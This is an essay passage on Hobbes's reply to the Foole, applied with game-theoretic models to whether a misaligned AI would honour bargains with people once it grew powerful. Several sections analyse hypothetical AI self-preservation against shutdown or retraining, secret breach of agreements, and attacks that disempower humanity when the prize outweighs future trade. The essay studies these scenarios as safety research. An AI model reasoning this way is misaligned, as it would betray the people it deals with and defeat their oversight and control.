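# Hobbes's Reply to the Foole and Whether an AI Would Keep Its Agreements Once Strong

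## What did the Foole claim, and how did Hobbes answer him?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagines an objector, the Foole, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him more. Hobbes answers that anyone who breaks an agreement risks losing the help of other people, and that nobody can live safely without that help. The argument matters to the rest of his political theory because he bases the state on an agreement. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the Foole's question about AI systems. They ask what reason a system that makes a bargain with people while it is weak will have to honour the bargain after it has grown strong.

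Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote *Leviathan* towards the end of a decade of exile in Paris. He had left England late in 1640, as civil war approached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* notes his royalist ties and says he may have feared punishment for defending absolute rule. According to the same encyclopedia's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he sought rational principles for building a state that would not collapse from within. He concluded that people should submit to a sovereign with undivided and unlimited power, since almost any government is better than civil war. Subjects create this sovereign by promising one another to obey. If reason allowed them to break that promise as soon as they could gain by it, the sovereign's power would have little basis.

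### The state of nature

Hobbes begins with a condition without government, which later writers call the state of nature. Nobody there has the authority to settle a dispute or the strength to enforce a settlement, so each person judges for himself what he needs and what he may do to get it.

In chapter 13, Hobbes first assumes that people in this condition are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others. But these differences never let one person claim a benefit that another could not also claim, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even closer in mental ability, since prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally over time. His claim is more about vulnerability than talent, since even the strongest man has to sleep.

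Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies, and since neither can trust the other to hold back, each is better off striking first. Hobbes calls this anticipation. A person masters everyone he can, by force or trickery, until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". When people are roughly equal, nobody can expect to reach that point and stay there.

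Hobbes calls the result war, by which he means a known readiness to fight, not constant fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody farms or builds much under such conditions, because someone else may take what they produce, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this at one time, but he pointed to countries that had fallen into civil war, and to sovereigns, who have no ruler above them and keep their weapons aimed at each other across their frontiers.

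### Covenants and the danger of going first

Hobbes's way out of the state of war relies on what he calls laws of nature, which are rules that reason discovers. They forbid a person to do what destroys his life or takes away the means of preserving it. The most basic law is to seek peace wherever there is some hope of getting it. From this Hobbes derives a second law, that each person should give up his right to everything, provided that others do the same.

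A contract is a mutual transfer of rights. Many contracts are completed on the spot, as when a buyer pays cash and carries the goods away. A covenant is a contract in which at least one party is to perform later and must "in the meantime be trusted". If one side hands over its part today and the other is to deliver next month, the side that acts today is the first performer and the other is the second.

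In chapter 14, Hobbes writes that whoever performs first in the state of nature "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition or greed when people have no coercive power to fear. If neither side has yet performed, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. A common power, meaning an authority with the right and the force to compel both sides, removes the danger of going first and so removes the excuse for not performing. Hobbes also requires that the suspicion come from something that happened after the parties made the covenant, because a fact that did not stop a person from promising cannot release him from performing.

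The party who performs second has much less reason to complain, since the other side has already done its part. Hobbes gives the example of a prisoner of war whose captor spares his life and trusts him to pay a ransom. The prisoner must pay, even though he promised out of fear. Likewise, a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises.

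*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) puts numbers on the difference between the two positions. Suppose each party receives 4 if both keep the covenant and 0 if both break it. If only one keeps it, that party receives −2 and the other receives 3. If *p* is the probability that the other side will keep its word, then keeping is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and breaking is worth 3*p*. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, so a party that must act without knowing what the other will do should keep the covenant only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. The second performer has already seen the other side perform, so *p* is 1, and keeping is worth 4 while breaking is worth 3.

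On those numbers the second performer has an easy choice, but the Foole disputes the numbers. He asks why someone who has already received the goods should end up with less by withholding what he owes. The same article gives the Foole 6 for a breach that nobody detects. If 6 replaces 3, breaking the agreement leaves a party better off whatever the other side does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes has to show that the Foole is not justified in expecting the 6.

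### What the Foole claims

Chapter 15 opens with the third law of nature, "that men perform their covenants made". Without it, Hobbes says, covenants are empty words and people remain at war. He then defines injustice as failing to perform a covenant, and nothing else. So anyone who denies that justice exists is denying that reason requires people to keep covenants.

The Foole denies this. Hobbes borrows him from the Psalms, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God, and has him say that there is no justice either. ("Foole" is the 1651 spelling, which many scholars keep.) The Foole argues that because each person has the care of his own survival and contentment, each may reasonably do whatever he thinks serves those ends, including making or not making covenants, and keeping or breaking them.

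The Foole admits that covenants exist and that people may call breaking them injustice if they like, but he asks whether injustice may sometimes agree with the kind of reason that tells everyone to pursue his own good. As the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf explains, when the Foole is the second to perform, he already has everything the covenant promised him, and performing would require him to give something up and gain nothing more.

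Hobbes's Foole also finds breaking an agreement most reasonable when the prize is so large that the winner can ignore "not only the dispraise and revilings, but also the power of other men". Hobbes gives two examples in which gaining a throne cancels the offence. Jupiter overthrew his father Saturn, yet the people who believed this still worshipped Jupiter as the punisher of injustice. English law, as the jurist Edward Coke reported it, held that an heir to the crown condemned for treason would still inherit, and that the condemnation lapsed the moment he did. Hobbes calls the reasoning specious and sets out to show that it is false.

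### The reply, step by step

Hobbes first sets aside promises between people who have no security that either will perform, since those are not valid covenants. That leaves cases where the other party has already performed, or where a common power is ready to make it perform. In both cases, the person deciding whether to keep his word need not fear that he will keep it alone, so he cannot plead self-defence. The remaining question is whether performing is "against reason; that is, against the benefit" of that person.

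Hobbes accepts the Foole's standard that an act is reasonable if it serves the agent, and he tries to show that keeping the covenant meets it. He does not argue that promises are sacred or that the injured party deserves better. The rest of his argument depends on facts about what happens to people who break their word.

Hobbes next distinguishes a reasonable choice from a lucky one. A man who does something that, as far as anyone can foresee, tends to his own destruction has chosen badly, even if an accident he could not have expected turns it to his advantage. A driver who gets home drunk without hitting anyone has not shown that drunk driving is sensible. The Foole's examples of kings and gods who won therefore prove little, because their choices should be judged by what they could reasonably have expected beforehand.

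Hobbes's reply depends most on his next premise, that in a condition of war no one can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without confederates, people who have joined together for defence. Every confederate expects the same protection from the group as the others do. Someone who says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can expect no safety beyond "what can be had from his own single power", which is very little when people are roughly equal.

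Hobbes replies that the Foole reveals his view by acting on it, even if he never intends to announce it. Whoever breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks he may reasonably do so. If the group recognizes that he thinks this way, it will refuse him or throw him out, and alone he will die. It would take him in or let him stay only by mistake. People do make such mistakes, and Hobbes never denies that some covenant-breakers have lived long and comfortably. But a man cannot foresee other people's errors or count on them, so he cannot reasonably make them "the means of his security".

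Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, reads Hobbes's argument as condemning a policy of breaking covenants whenever that serves one's interest, which leaves room for the occasional breach that happens to turn out well. This seems the better reading, because a man who follows such a policy risks his place in the group every time he acts on it and needs the group to stay mistaken about him for the rest of his life.

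Lovett observes in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding* that few passages in Hobbes have drawn as much criticism as his reply to the Foole. Many critics object to the step from breaking a covenant to declaring oneself a breaker, because a breach that nobody discovers declares nothing. Scholars still disagree about whether Hobbes can meet that objection.

### The throne

Hobbes answers the case of the stolen kingdom separately, giving two reasons against seizing sovereignty by rebellion. Although a rebel may succeed, he cannot reasonably expect to, "but rather the contrary". And if he does win the crown, he teaches others to take it from him the same way. The Foole had also mentioned winning the kingdom of heaven by unjust violence, which Hobbes dismisses as frivolous because the only imaginable way to heaven is to keep covenants.

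The first reason is a forecast that applies the distinction between reasonable and lucky choices to rebellion, and it is only as good as the odds Hobbes assumes. A rebel with overwhelming force and good information about his enemies could reasonably expect to win, so the forecast would give him no reason to hold back. The second reason, that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel, applies even after he has won, because he has shown that the throne can be taken. Still, it assumes that someone else is strong enough to try. Neither reason applies to the most extreme version of the Foole's case, in which the prize puts the winner permanently beyond everyone else's power. Hobbes seems to have thought that no human being could be in that position, though he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power alone, without any covenant.

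### What the reply takes for granted

Taken together, the main reply and the passage on rebellion rest on four premises about the agent who is thinking of breaking a covenant.

1. The agent needs others. Without their help it cannot secure its own survival.
2. The agent cannot count on going undetected. It has to expect that the people it depends on will find out what it does.
3. The agent cannot count on winning alone. It may defeat the others, but it has no good grounds for expecting to.
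4. The agent has a future to lose. The help that others would withdraw is help that it will want later on.

Hobbes states the first of these outright and argues for the next two, at least briefly. He never mentions the last, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. Robson shows what happens without it by imagining a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract, hide the fact for that long, and spend the money on something that means a great deal to him. It is hard to call this man a fool, since he would die before the group could find out and exile him.

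Hobbes's reply is strongest when the agent both needs other people and can be beaten by them. These conditions are easy to confuse because, for the people Hobbes describes, both follow from rough equality. But one can hold without the other. A hermit with ample supplies may need nobody and still lose any fight he starts, while a conqueror who is certain of victory may still need the conquered to grow his food.

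### The same bargain with an AI

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed that AI systems should be able to make legally binding contracts with people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of people who promise an AI some computing power for its own purposes, in return for its promise of the cure for a deadly cancer. If the people perform first, such a bargain becomes a covenant of the kind Hobbes discusses. They give the AI machines to run on and the freedom to use them as it sees fit. Afterwards the AI is to deliver work, such as medical research, and to respect the property of the people who performed first. The AI is then in the Foole's position, because it has already received its benefit and must decide whether to perform.

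Hobbes says that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept or make a transfer of right. That objection, at least, does not apply to an AI that can discuss the terms of a bargain. Hobbes's reply to the Foole requires an agent that plans ahead and can lose what it is planning for, but the agent need not fear death as Hobbes's people do. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have reason to resist being switched off or reprogrammed because either would stop it from reaching its goals. They are writing about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals the people around them do not share. The Foole's question would hardly come up for an AI that already wanted what its partners wanted.

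Hobbes confines his reply to two situations, and only the one in which the other party has already performed fits this bargain well. The other requires a power that can compel performance, and courts do not enforce this bargain as they would a loan. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems have neither rights nor duties under present law, and that contracts with them are unenforceable at best. Even if the law changed, it could not deal with the worst breach, in which the AI disempowers or destroys the other side, since there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue".

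The bargain is also harder to keep than the prisoner's ransom. The prisoner's obligation ends when he pays. The AI's research may end as well, but its forbearance, which means not taking other people's property even when it could, has no end date. The people also perform first by giving the AI computing power and freedom of action, which might make it stronger and so change the balance of power between the parties.

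Hobbes's rules leave the AI little room to use its growth in power as an excuse for breaking the agreement. Everyone could foresee that growth when they made the bargain, and a fact that did not prevent the promise cannot cancel it. Nor could people later back out because the AI is alien. Hobbes rejects the same excuse from those who would break faith with heretics: a fault that is enough to discharge a covenant should have been enough to prevent it. But these rules concern what the parties owe each other, while the Foole asked whether keeping a covenant is in one's interest.

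*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a blunt modern version of the Foole's argument. The researchers imagine an AI that people could still shut down and that is indifferent to what people want. It offers to use a significant share of the universe's resources for a future humanity would find wonderful if people let it grow into a superintelligence. The researchers advise against accepting because, they argue, nobody could then punish the AI for breaking its promise, and it would have no practical reason to keep it. This is the Foole's extreme case, with the AI's growth in place of the seizure of a crown.

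How much an AI's growing power weakens Hobbes's reply depends on how powerful the AI is. Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels. People can reliably control a low-power system however much its goals conflict with theirs; the example given is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. A moderate-power system might escape control but would run a real risk in an open conflict. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Hobbes's state of nature in chapter 13 matches the moderate level, where each side can hurt the other and neither can be sure of winning, and it includes nobody like a high-power AI. A low-power system is more like a subject under a common power, since its owner can stop it at will.

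The premise most clearly at risk is that the agent cannot count on winning alone, since a high-power AI is by definition one that can. The premise that the agent needs others is also at risk, though perhaps not at the same time. Salib and Goldstein write that high-power systems may need nothing from humans, but also think people could stay useful to AIs far more capable than themselves, because even a party that is better at everything can gain by focusing on what it does best and leaving other tasks to others.

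A more capable AI might be better at hiding its breaches. If it became strong enough, it would not need to hide them, because the people who discovered them could do nothing about them.

The premise about the future does not obviously weaken as an AI grows stronger. An AI that expects to run for centuries has more to lose than any human, provided that others still control something it wants. But Salib and Goldstein argue that a company that owns a misaligned AI has every incentive to switch it off or reprogram it, and that an AI that already expects this has little to fear from further penalties. Such an AI could be in much the same position as Robson's man with three months to live, even while it was still quite weak.

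## How much must an agent value the future before keeping its word pays?

Hobbes's reply assumes that a covenant-breaker has a future to lose, but Hobbes never asks how much he must stand to lose before keeping his word is in his interest. That depends on how much he would gain by breaking it and on what other people's later help is worth to him now. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express both as numbers.

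### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose whether to keep an agreement without knowing what the other will do. If both keep it, each receives 3. If both break it, each receives 1. If only one breaks it, the one who breaks it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each does better by breaking it whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both break it and receive 1 each, when they could have had 3.

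Now suppose the same two parties meet every period and neither knows of a last meeting. Each can base its conduct on what the other did before. A party that follows a trigger strategy keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again. Hobbes's confederates do much the same when they throw out a man who has broken his covenant.

An agent whose partner follows a trigger strategy has to compare payoffs that arrive at different times. It does so with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit received a period later. A unit received two periods later is worth δ², and so on. Keeping the agreement for ever brings 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

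3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If T is the payoff for breaking faith alone, R the payoff when both keep faith and P the payoff when both break it, the general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At a δ of 0.4, keeping the agreement is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7. At 0.8, keeping it is worth 15 and breaking it 9. Game theorists call this influence of later dealings on present choices the shadow of the future.

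Past payoffs don't affect the calculation, because the agent keeps them whatever it does next. An agent that has already collected a payoff of 3 a hundred times faces the same comparison as one that is just starting.

### The second performer

The Foole, unlike these players, chooses after his partner has performed. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) illustrates the Foole's position with a case from David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's labour, but once the first crop is in, its owner has nothing to gain this season by helping with the second. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. Hume's solution resembles Hobbes's in that the farmer will want help again next year, and nobody will help a man who failed to return it.

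Let G be what the second performer gains by withholding his part, and let b be what he loses in every later period because nobody will trust him to go second again. The later losses add up to δb/(1 − δ). Keeping faith pays if they are at least as large as G, which gives

δ ≥ G/(G + b).

Suppose a farmer gives up 2 in labour when he helps for a day and gains 3 in corn when he is helped. If he refuses to return the help, he saves 2 this year and loses the net gain of 1 in every later year. He should keep his word if his δ is at least two-thirds. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs above fit the same rule, with G and b both equal to 2.

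The rule also shows that the threshold rises with the prize. If a breach is worth 9 periods of future dealings, δ must be at least 0.9 for the agent to keep its word. The threshold is 0.99 for a breach worth 99 periods and 0.999 for one worth 999. For any δ below 1, some prize is large enough to make breach the better choice. This supports the Foole's claim that breach is most reasonable when the prize is a kingdom.

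It supports the Foole even though the rule favors Hobbes by assuming that the others learn of the breach at once and that they can and will withhold b permanently.

### Patience and the chance of a next time

The discount factor, δ, is the product of two largely unrelated quantities. Patience, β, is the present worth of a unit that is certain to arrive next period, and s is the chance that dealings will last until then. (Vanderschraaf uses only the chance of another round.) Even a patient agent, with a β of 0.99, should break the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma above if it thinks dealings have only a 40 per cent chance of continuing, because its δ is then about 0.4. Robson's man with three months to live is in the same position.

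An AI might be far more patient than a person. It does not age, and if its goal can be met as well in a century as tomorrow, its β may be very close to 1. But its owner has much control over s. As Salib and Goldstein point out, a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent, and software companies routinely retire old versions of their products.

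Deletion ends the AI's dealings, and retraining ends them as far as its present goals are concerned. Replacement can have much the same effect. Salib and Goldstein imagine a company that is forbidden to delete a misaligned model, so it gives nearly all its computers to a successor and leaves the old model almost none to run on.

Suppose a perfectly patient AI trades with people once a month and expects a one-in-twelve chance each month that its owner will delete, retrain or replace it. Its δ is 11/12, so it should keep an agreement only if breaking it would gain the AI no more than eleven months of trade would. More patience could not raise that limit, because the AI's β is already 1.

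How far ahead an AI has reason to look depends on how long its goals last, which may be longer than any one program runs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies of a system with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. Deleting one copy would then barely shorten that decision-maker's horizon. Similarly, an AI that expected its successors to share its goals could take a long view even if its own run were about to end. The more reliably owners correct misaligned goals, the less reason a misaligned system has to keep its agreements with them before it is corrected.

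### A known last round

Uncertainty about when dealings will end lowers δ, but knowing exactly when they will end can undermine cooperation even more. Suppose two parties know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so each breaks the agreement. In the ninth, each knows that the other will break it in the tenth whatever happens now, so each breaks it in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It holds however patient the parties are, even when δ is 1.

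If two parties face a one-in-ten chance after every round that their dealings will end, they too can expect ten rounds on average. But they never know in advance which round will be the last, and with a δ of 0.9 they can keep cooperating.

Vanderschraaf reports an argument by the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms that the parties need not know the exact date of their last covenant, only an upper limit on how many they can make. Nobody will live to make a million covenants, so if a person ever reached the last possible one he would break it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier covenant. Taken at face value, this would defeat Hobbes's reply for every mortal being. According to Skyrms, the reply survives because the argument needs common knowledge: each party must know the limit and know that the other is rational, must know that the other knows this, and so on without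 end. People seldom have such knowledge, and without it the reasoning has no last round to start from.

Experiments suggest that cooperation does unravel in this way, but slowly. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players in games with a known end learn to cooperate until a certain round and then stop. Those who establish cooperation first break it earlier as they gain experience. They seem to learn backward induction one step at a time, and an agent that reasoned further ahead might need less practice.

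AI companies sometimes set the last round by retiring a model. In January 2026 OpenAI posted a notice that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. If a model and its partners knew its retirement date, they would be in the position of the players with exactly ten rounds. An uncertain date gives an AI more reason to keep its agreements than a fixed one, even when the expected lifespan is the same.

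### What the folk theorems establish

The trigger-strategy calculation is a simple case of the folk theorems, which identify the average payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium when a game repeats without a known end and the players value the future enough. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved an early folk theorem in 1950 but never published it. The name comes from the years when game theorists knew such results only by word of mouth.

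Vanderschraaf reads Hobbes's reply to the Foole as an informal folk-theorem argument, and he has proved versions of it for communities whose members change partners. Yet he answers "It depends" when he asks whether Hobbes refuted the Foole.

One difficulty is that folk theorems also allow equilibria in which covenants are broken. Everyone always breaking them is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to perform. In other equilibria one party exploits another some of the time, and the victim puts up with it because refusing all dealings would be worse. Vanderschraaf credits Skyrms with seeing that a folk theorem therefore shows only that keeping faith can be consistent with reason, not that reason requires it, as Hobbes wants to show.

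The Foole's best choice therefore depends on his neighbours. If they perform for everyone, including known cheats, he does best to break every covenant. If they hardly ever perform, he should take advantage of the rare one who does. He has reason to keep his word only among people who reward performance and punish breach, and Vanderschraaf objects that Hobbes gives no argument that the Foole lives among such people. This objection is a little harsh, since Hobbes says that a group endangers itself by keeping a covenant-breaker. But the danger gives each member a reason to want the man gone, which is weaker than a reason to take on the burden of expelling him.

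With the earlier payoffs, whether keeping agreements pays also depends on what the agent expects its partner to do. Suppose the agent must choose between following a trigger strategy and breaking every agreement, and thinks its partner will do one or the other. At a δ of exactly 0.5, the trigger strategy does as well as constant breach only if the agent is certain that its partner will follow it too. At 0.6, the agent must think there is at least a one-half chance that its partner will follow it, and at 0.75, at least a one-fifth chance. A δ of 0.5 or more therefore makes cooperation possible, and a higher δ reduces the trust the agent needs, but it always needs some.

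Experimental results are consistent with this. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) gathered data from many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium.

Another experiment, *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against robots, which removed most of the guesswork about the partner. The best policy was to cooperate in every round if the chance of another round was above 0.5, and never to cooperate otherwise. The share of subjects who cooperated in the first round rose from 9.5 per cent when that chance was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. This rise was much steeper than in experiments where people play each other. Still, about a quarter of the subjects did not follow the better policy at 0.7.

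### Trade between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to people and a misaligned AI of moderate power. They begin with a single encounter under present law, which they call the state of nature. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an attack by the AI includes anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

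| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with larger numbers. A successful attacker takes resources the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them. Salib and Goldstein stress that the order of the payoffs matters and the exact figures do not, though they add that some of their later results depend on the exact figures.

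People might try to escape the dilemma by promising not to delete the AI, which would also raise its s. Salib and Goldstein model such a legal right as a transfer of 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys them. That is more than the 1,000 the AI would get from open conflict, and people keep 3,500. But the arrangement is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting. They would then keep at most 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if they did, the AI would do better to attack.

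The promise is also hard to believe, because people must give something up in every period to keep it. Salib and Goldstein note that if the AI expects people to withdraw the right eventually, the game ends in a round of open conflict, and cooperation unravels backward from that round.

Their own proposal is trade. They give a single exchange of goods the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same prisoner's dilemma as before. If courts enforce contracts with AI systems, a party that takes the goods without paying faces a lawsuit and ends up with 2 instead of 5, so ordinary breach never leaves it better off. In Hobbes's terms, the courts are a common power for small agreements. The only remaining temptation is to attack, which would also eliminate the courts.

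In each round of the combined game, either side may trade, for a gain of 3, or attack. An attack ends the game with the payoffs in the table. Attacking an unprepared partner yields 5,000, while 1,667 rounds of trade yield 5,001. Salib and Goldstein argue that from that point on, trade is worth more than any attack, and both sides can believe each other's commitment to it.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 in total, there is still another equilibrium, in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that the payoffs to cooperation are far greater in their model. How much greater they must be depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to trade. Suppose an agent must decide at the outset whether to attack or to trade throughout. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, the agent should trade only if it is about 99.9 per cent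 sure that the other side will trade too. If it is only 50 per cent sure, trade must be worth at least 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds.

### What discounting does to the result

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model, remarking in a footnote that including it "would, in general, simply mean more iterations were required". That is true only when δ is very high. Endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. The rule for a second performer gives the same figure. An attacker gains 4,997 more than it would from trading this round but loses 3 in every later round, so δ must be at least 4,997/5,000, or 0.9994, for keeping the agreement to pay.

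| Discount factor | Present worth of endless trade | Rounds needed to exceed 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | No number is enough |

Whether a δ of 0.9994 is demanding depends on how long a round lasts. In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) interviewed Salib and drew out a version of the model in which the two sides choose afresh every day. With daily rounds, an AI could discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still meet this threshold, which does not seem impossible. A perfectly patient AI would meet it if it expected to last another 1,667 days on average, or a little over four and a half years. An AI that expected to last only a year would value the trade at about 1,095 and would do better to attack. With weekly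 rounds, a perfectly patient AI would have to expect to last about thirty-two more years.

The same threshold applies to people, because both sides face the same payoffs. A company that plans to replace its AI next year has little future trade with it to protect.

Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, so it would be unfair to hold them to a threshold of exactly 0.9994. Some changes to the calculation would also help their case. It treats the 5,000 as arriving all at once, but a conqueror would probably use what it had seized over many years, so discounting would reduce the value of that too. Trade might also grow. If each round's gain were 0.05 per cent larger than the one before, endless trade at a δ of 0.999 would be worth nearly 6,000, although richer partners would also be more tempting to rob. None of these changes removes the threshold. For any fixed prize and any steady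 gain from trade, some agents will discount the future too heavily for trade to deter them, however many rounds are added.

### What an attacker keeps

The figure of 1,667 rounds also depends on Salib and Goldstein's assumption that a player that attacks ends up with the total shown in the table, however many rounds of trade came before. An AI that has earned 4,500 from trade and then attacks an unprepared partner finishes with 5,000, not 9,500. Once it has earned more than 5,000, such an attack would make it poorer.

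It is hard to see why an attacker should lose what it has already earned. If an AI has spent its gains on computing power and used that power for its own goals, attacking does not undo that work. A war might destroy some of its savings, but in the model the attacker loses everything above the fixed total.

If the attacker keeps its past earnings, they drop out of the comparison, as they do in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. The AI then weighs 5,000 now against the trade still ahead. Without discounting, it keeps the peace only if it expects about 1,667 more rounds each time it chooses, however long it has already traded. The safety of peace therefore depends on how much future trade the AI expects. This accounting is more natural than Salib and Goldstein's, under which peace becomes safer as trade accumulates.

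The appendix to their article applies the same calculation to a smaller game of three rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 4 a round, and a player who ends the game while the other does not gets a total of 10. Breaking a contract without ending the game never benefits the breaker. The text and the solved table differ on whether the breaker gets 3 and the victim 2, or the reverse, but both figures are below 4. Three rounds of cooperation earn each player 12, more than the 10 from ending the game, so the players cooperate to the end.

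This seems to conflict with another statement by Salib and Goldstein, that cooperation emerges only if the game has no predetermined number of rounds. The appendix game has three, and both players know it. Cooperation survives there because backward induction undermines it only if someone would gain by breaking their word in the last round, and the fixed total removes that gain. A player who has cooperated twice has 8 and would finish with 12 by cooperating again, but with 10 by ending the game.

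If the player could keep the 8, ending the game in the third round would bring the total to 18 instead of 12. Both players would then end it in the third round and, by the same reasoning, in the second and then the first. The requirement that the game have no set end is therefore right for an attacker that keeps its earnings, but the game in the appendix doesn't need it.

Even there, cooperation has less of an advantage than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They call it the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to end the game or to cooperate has an expected payoff of 6 from either choice.

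Filan reminded Salib of a Cold War argument, which Filan attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do so today. Salib agreed that a war everyone could see coming would start at once, and that the same would happen if both sides could name a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile. A date two million years away would probably not matter. For peace to last, both sides have to think that trade might go on indefinitely.

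Filan then asked whether people should avoid finding out how long trade will last, since a discouraging answer could make the conflict start sooner. Salib agreed that ignorance on both sides was one option, but he thought that on balance people should want to know. He hopes that an AI already trading under the law would accept rules, such as limits on the pace of AI progress, that help keep trade worthwhile for longer.

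## Does the risk of a bad reputation still work when breaches can be hidden?

The thresholds for keeping one's word assume that everyone learns of a breach at once. Hobbes needs nearly the same assumption, because his covenant-breaker loses his confederates only if they find him out. In 1983 Gregory Kavka objected that reason favours the breach if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain is large enough. Robson considers this the most compelling objection to Hobbes's reply.

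Let G be what the agent gains by a breach, q the chance that others discover it, and L the present worth of the help they would then withhold. Breach pays when

G > qL.

Suppose a merchant owes a supplier 10 and would lose future trade worth 200 if he were caught keeping it. If discovery is certain, the breach leaves him 190 worse off. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, his expected loss of trade is 4, so he gains 6 on average. Breach pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. If he owes 100, it pays whenever the chance is below 50 per cent.

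The claim that cheats get caught in the end does not help Hobbes much, because the merchant can be almost sure of being caught eventually and still be right to carry on. If he repeats this breach whenever he can, at a 2 per cent risk each time, he will make about fifty breaches on average before someone discovers one. Each is worth 6 to him when he makes it, as long as the trade he stands to lose is still worth 200.

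### The Foole who keeps quiet

Hobbes may never have meant to answer the secret cheat. The political theorist Kinch Hoekstra thinks the reply is aimed at an explicit Foole, who announces that he will break covenants when it suits him. According to Kiesselbach's *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation* (2010), Hoekstra also includes acts so openly contemptuous of justice that they amount to an announcement. On this reading, Hobbes is only warning known covenant-breakers not to count on a group admitting them by mistake.

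On this reading, Hobbes's argument is sound, but the Foole can escape it by saying nothing. Peter Hayes answered Hoekstra that the silent fool is the only one worth arguing against. Robson agrees that Hobbes has the secret covenant-breaker in mind, because announcing a policy of breaking covenants would be strikingly imprudent. Hobbes's wording also supports Hayes. His Foole speaks in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue", so he seems to stay silent most of the time.

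The difficulty was fairly new to Hobbes when he wrote *Leviathan*. According to Kiesselbach, Hobbes had treated a sincere agreement in his earlier books as physically determining what a person would later do, so the person had no later chance to weigh whether he could get away with a breach. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes accepts that a person may sincerely agree and then break his word, so he has to show that breaking it is always unwise.

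Hobbes may have suspected that his reply had failed. In the Latin edition of 1668, he removed the claim that a man who breaks his covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so. Kiesselbach infers that Hobbes knew this was the weakest step in his argument, and points out that Hobbes never asks what follows if the covenant-breaker is safe. Hoekstra noticed the same deletion but thinks Hobbes was only adjusting a modest thesis, and one deleted clause is weak evidence for either view.

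Kiesselbach has better evidence in a passage soon after the reply, where Hobbes describes "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage" that makes a man scorn to owe his contentment to fraud or broken promises. Such a man would keep a covenant even when nobody was watching. But he would not do it for his own benefit, the only kind of reason the Foole accepts, and Hobbes says this courage is "rarely found".

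### Rules for people who cannot trust their own estimates

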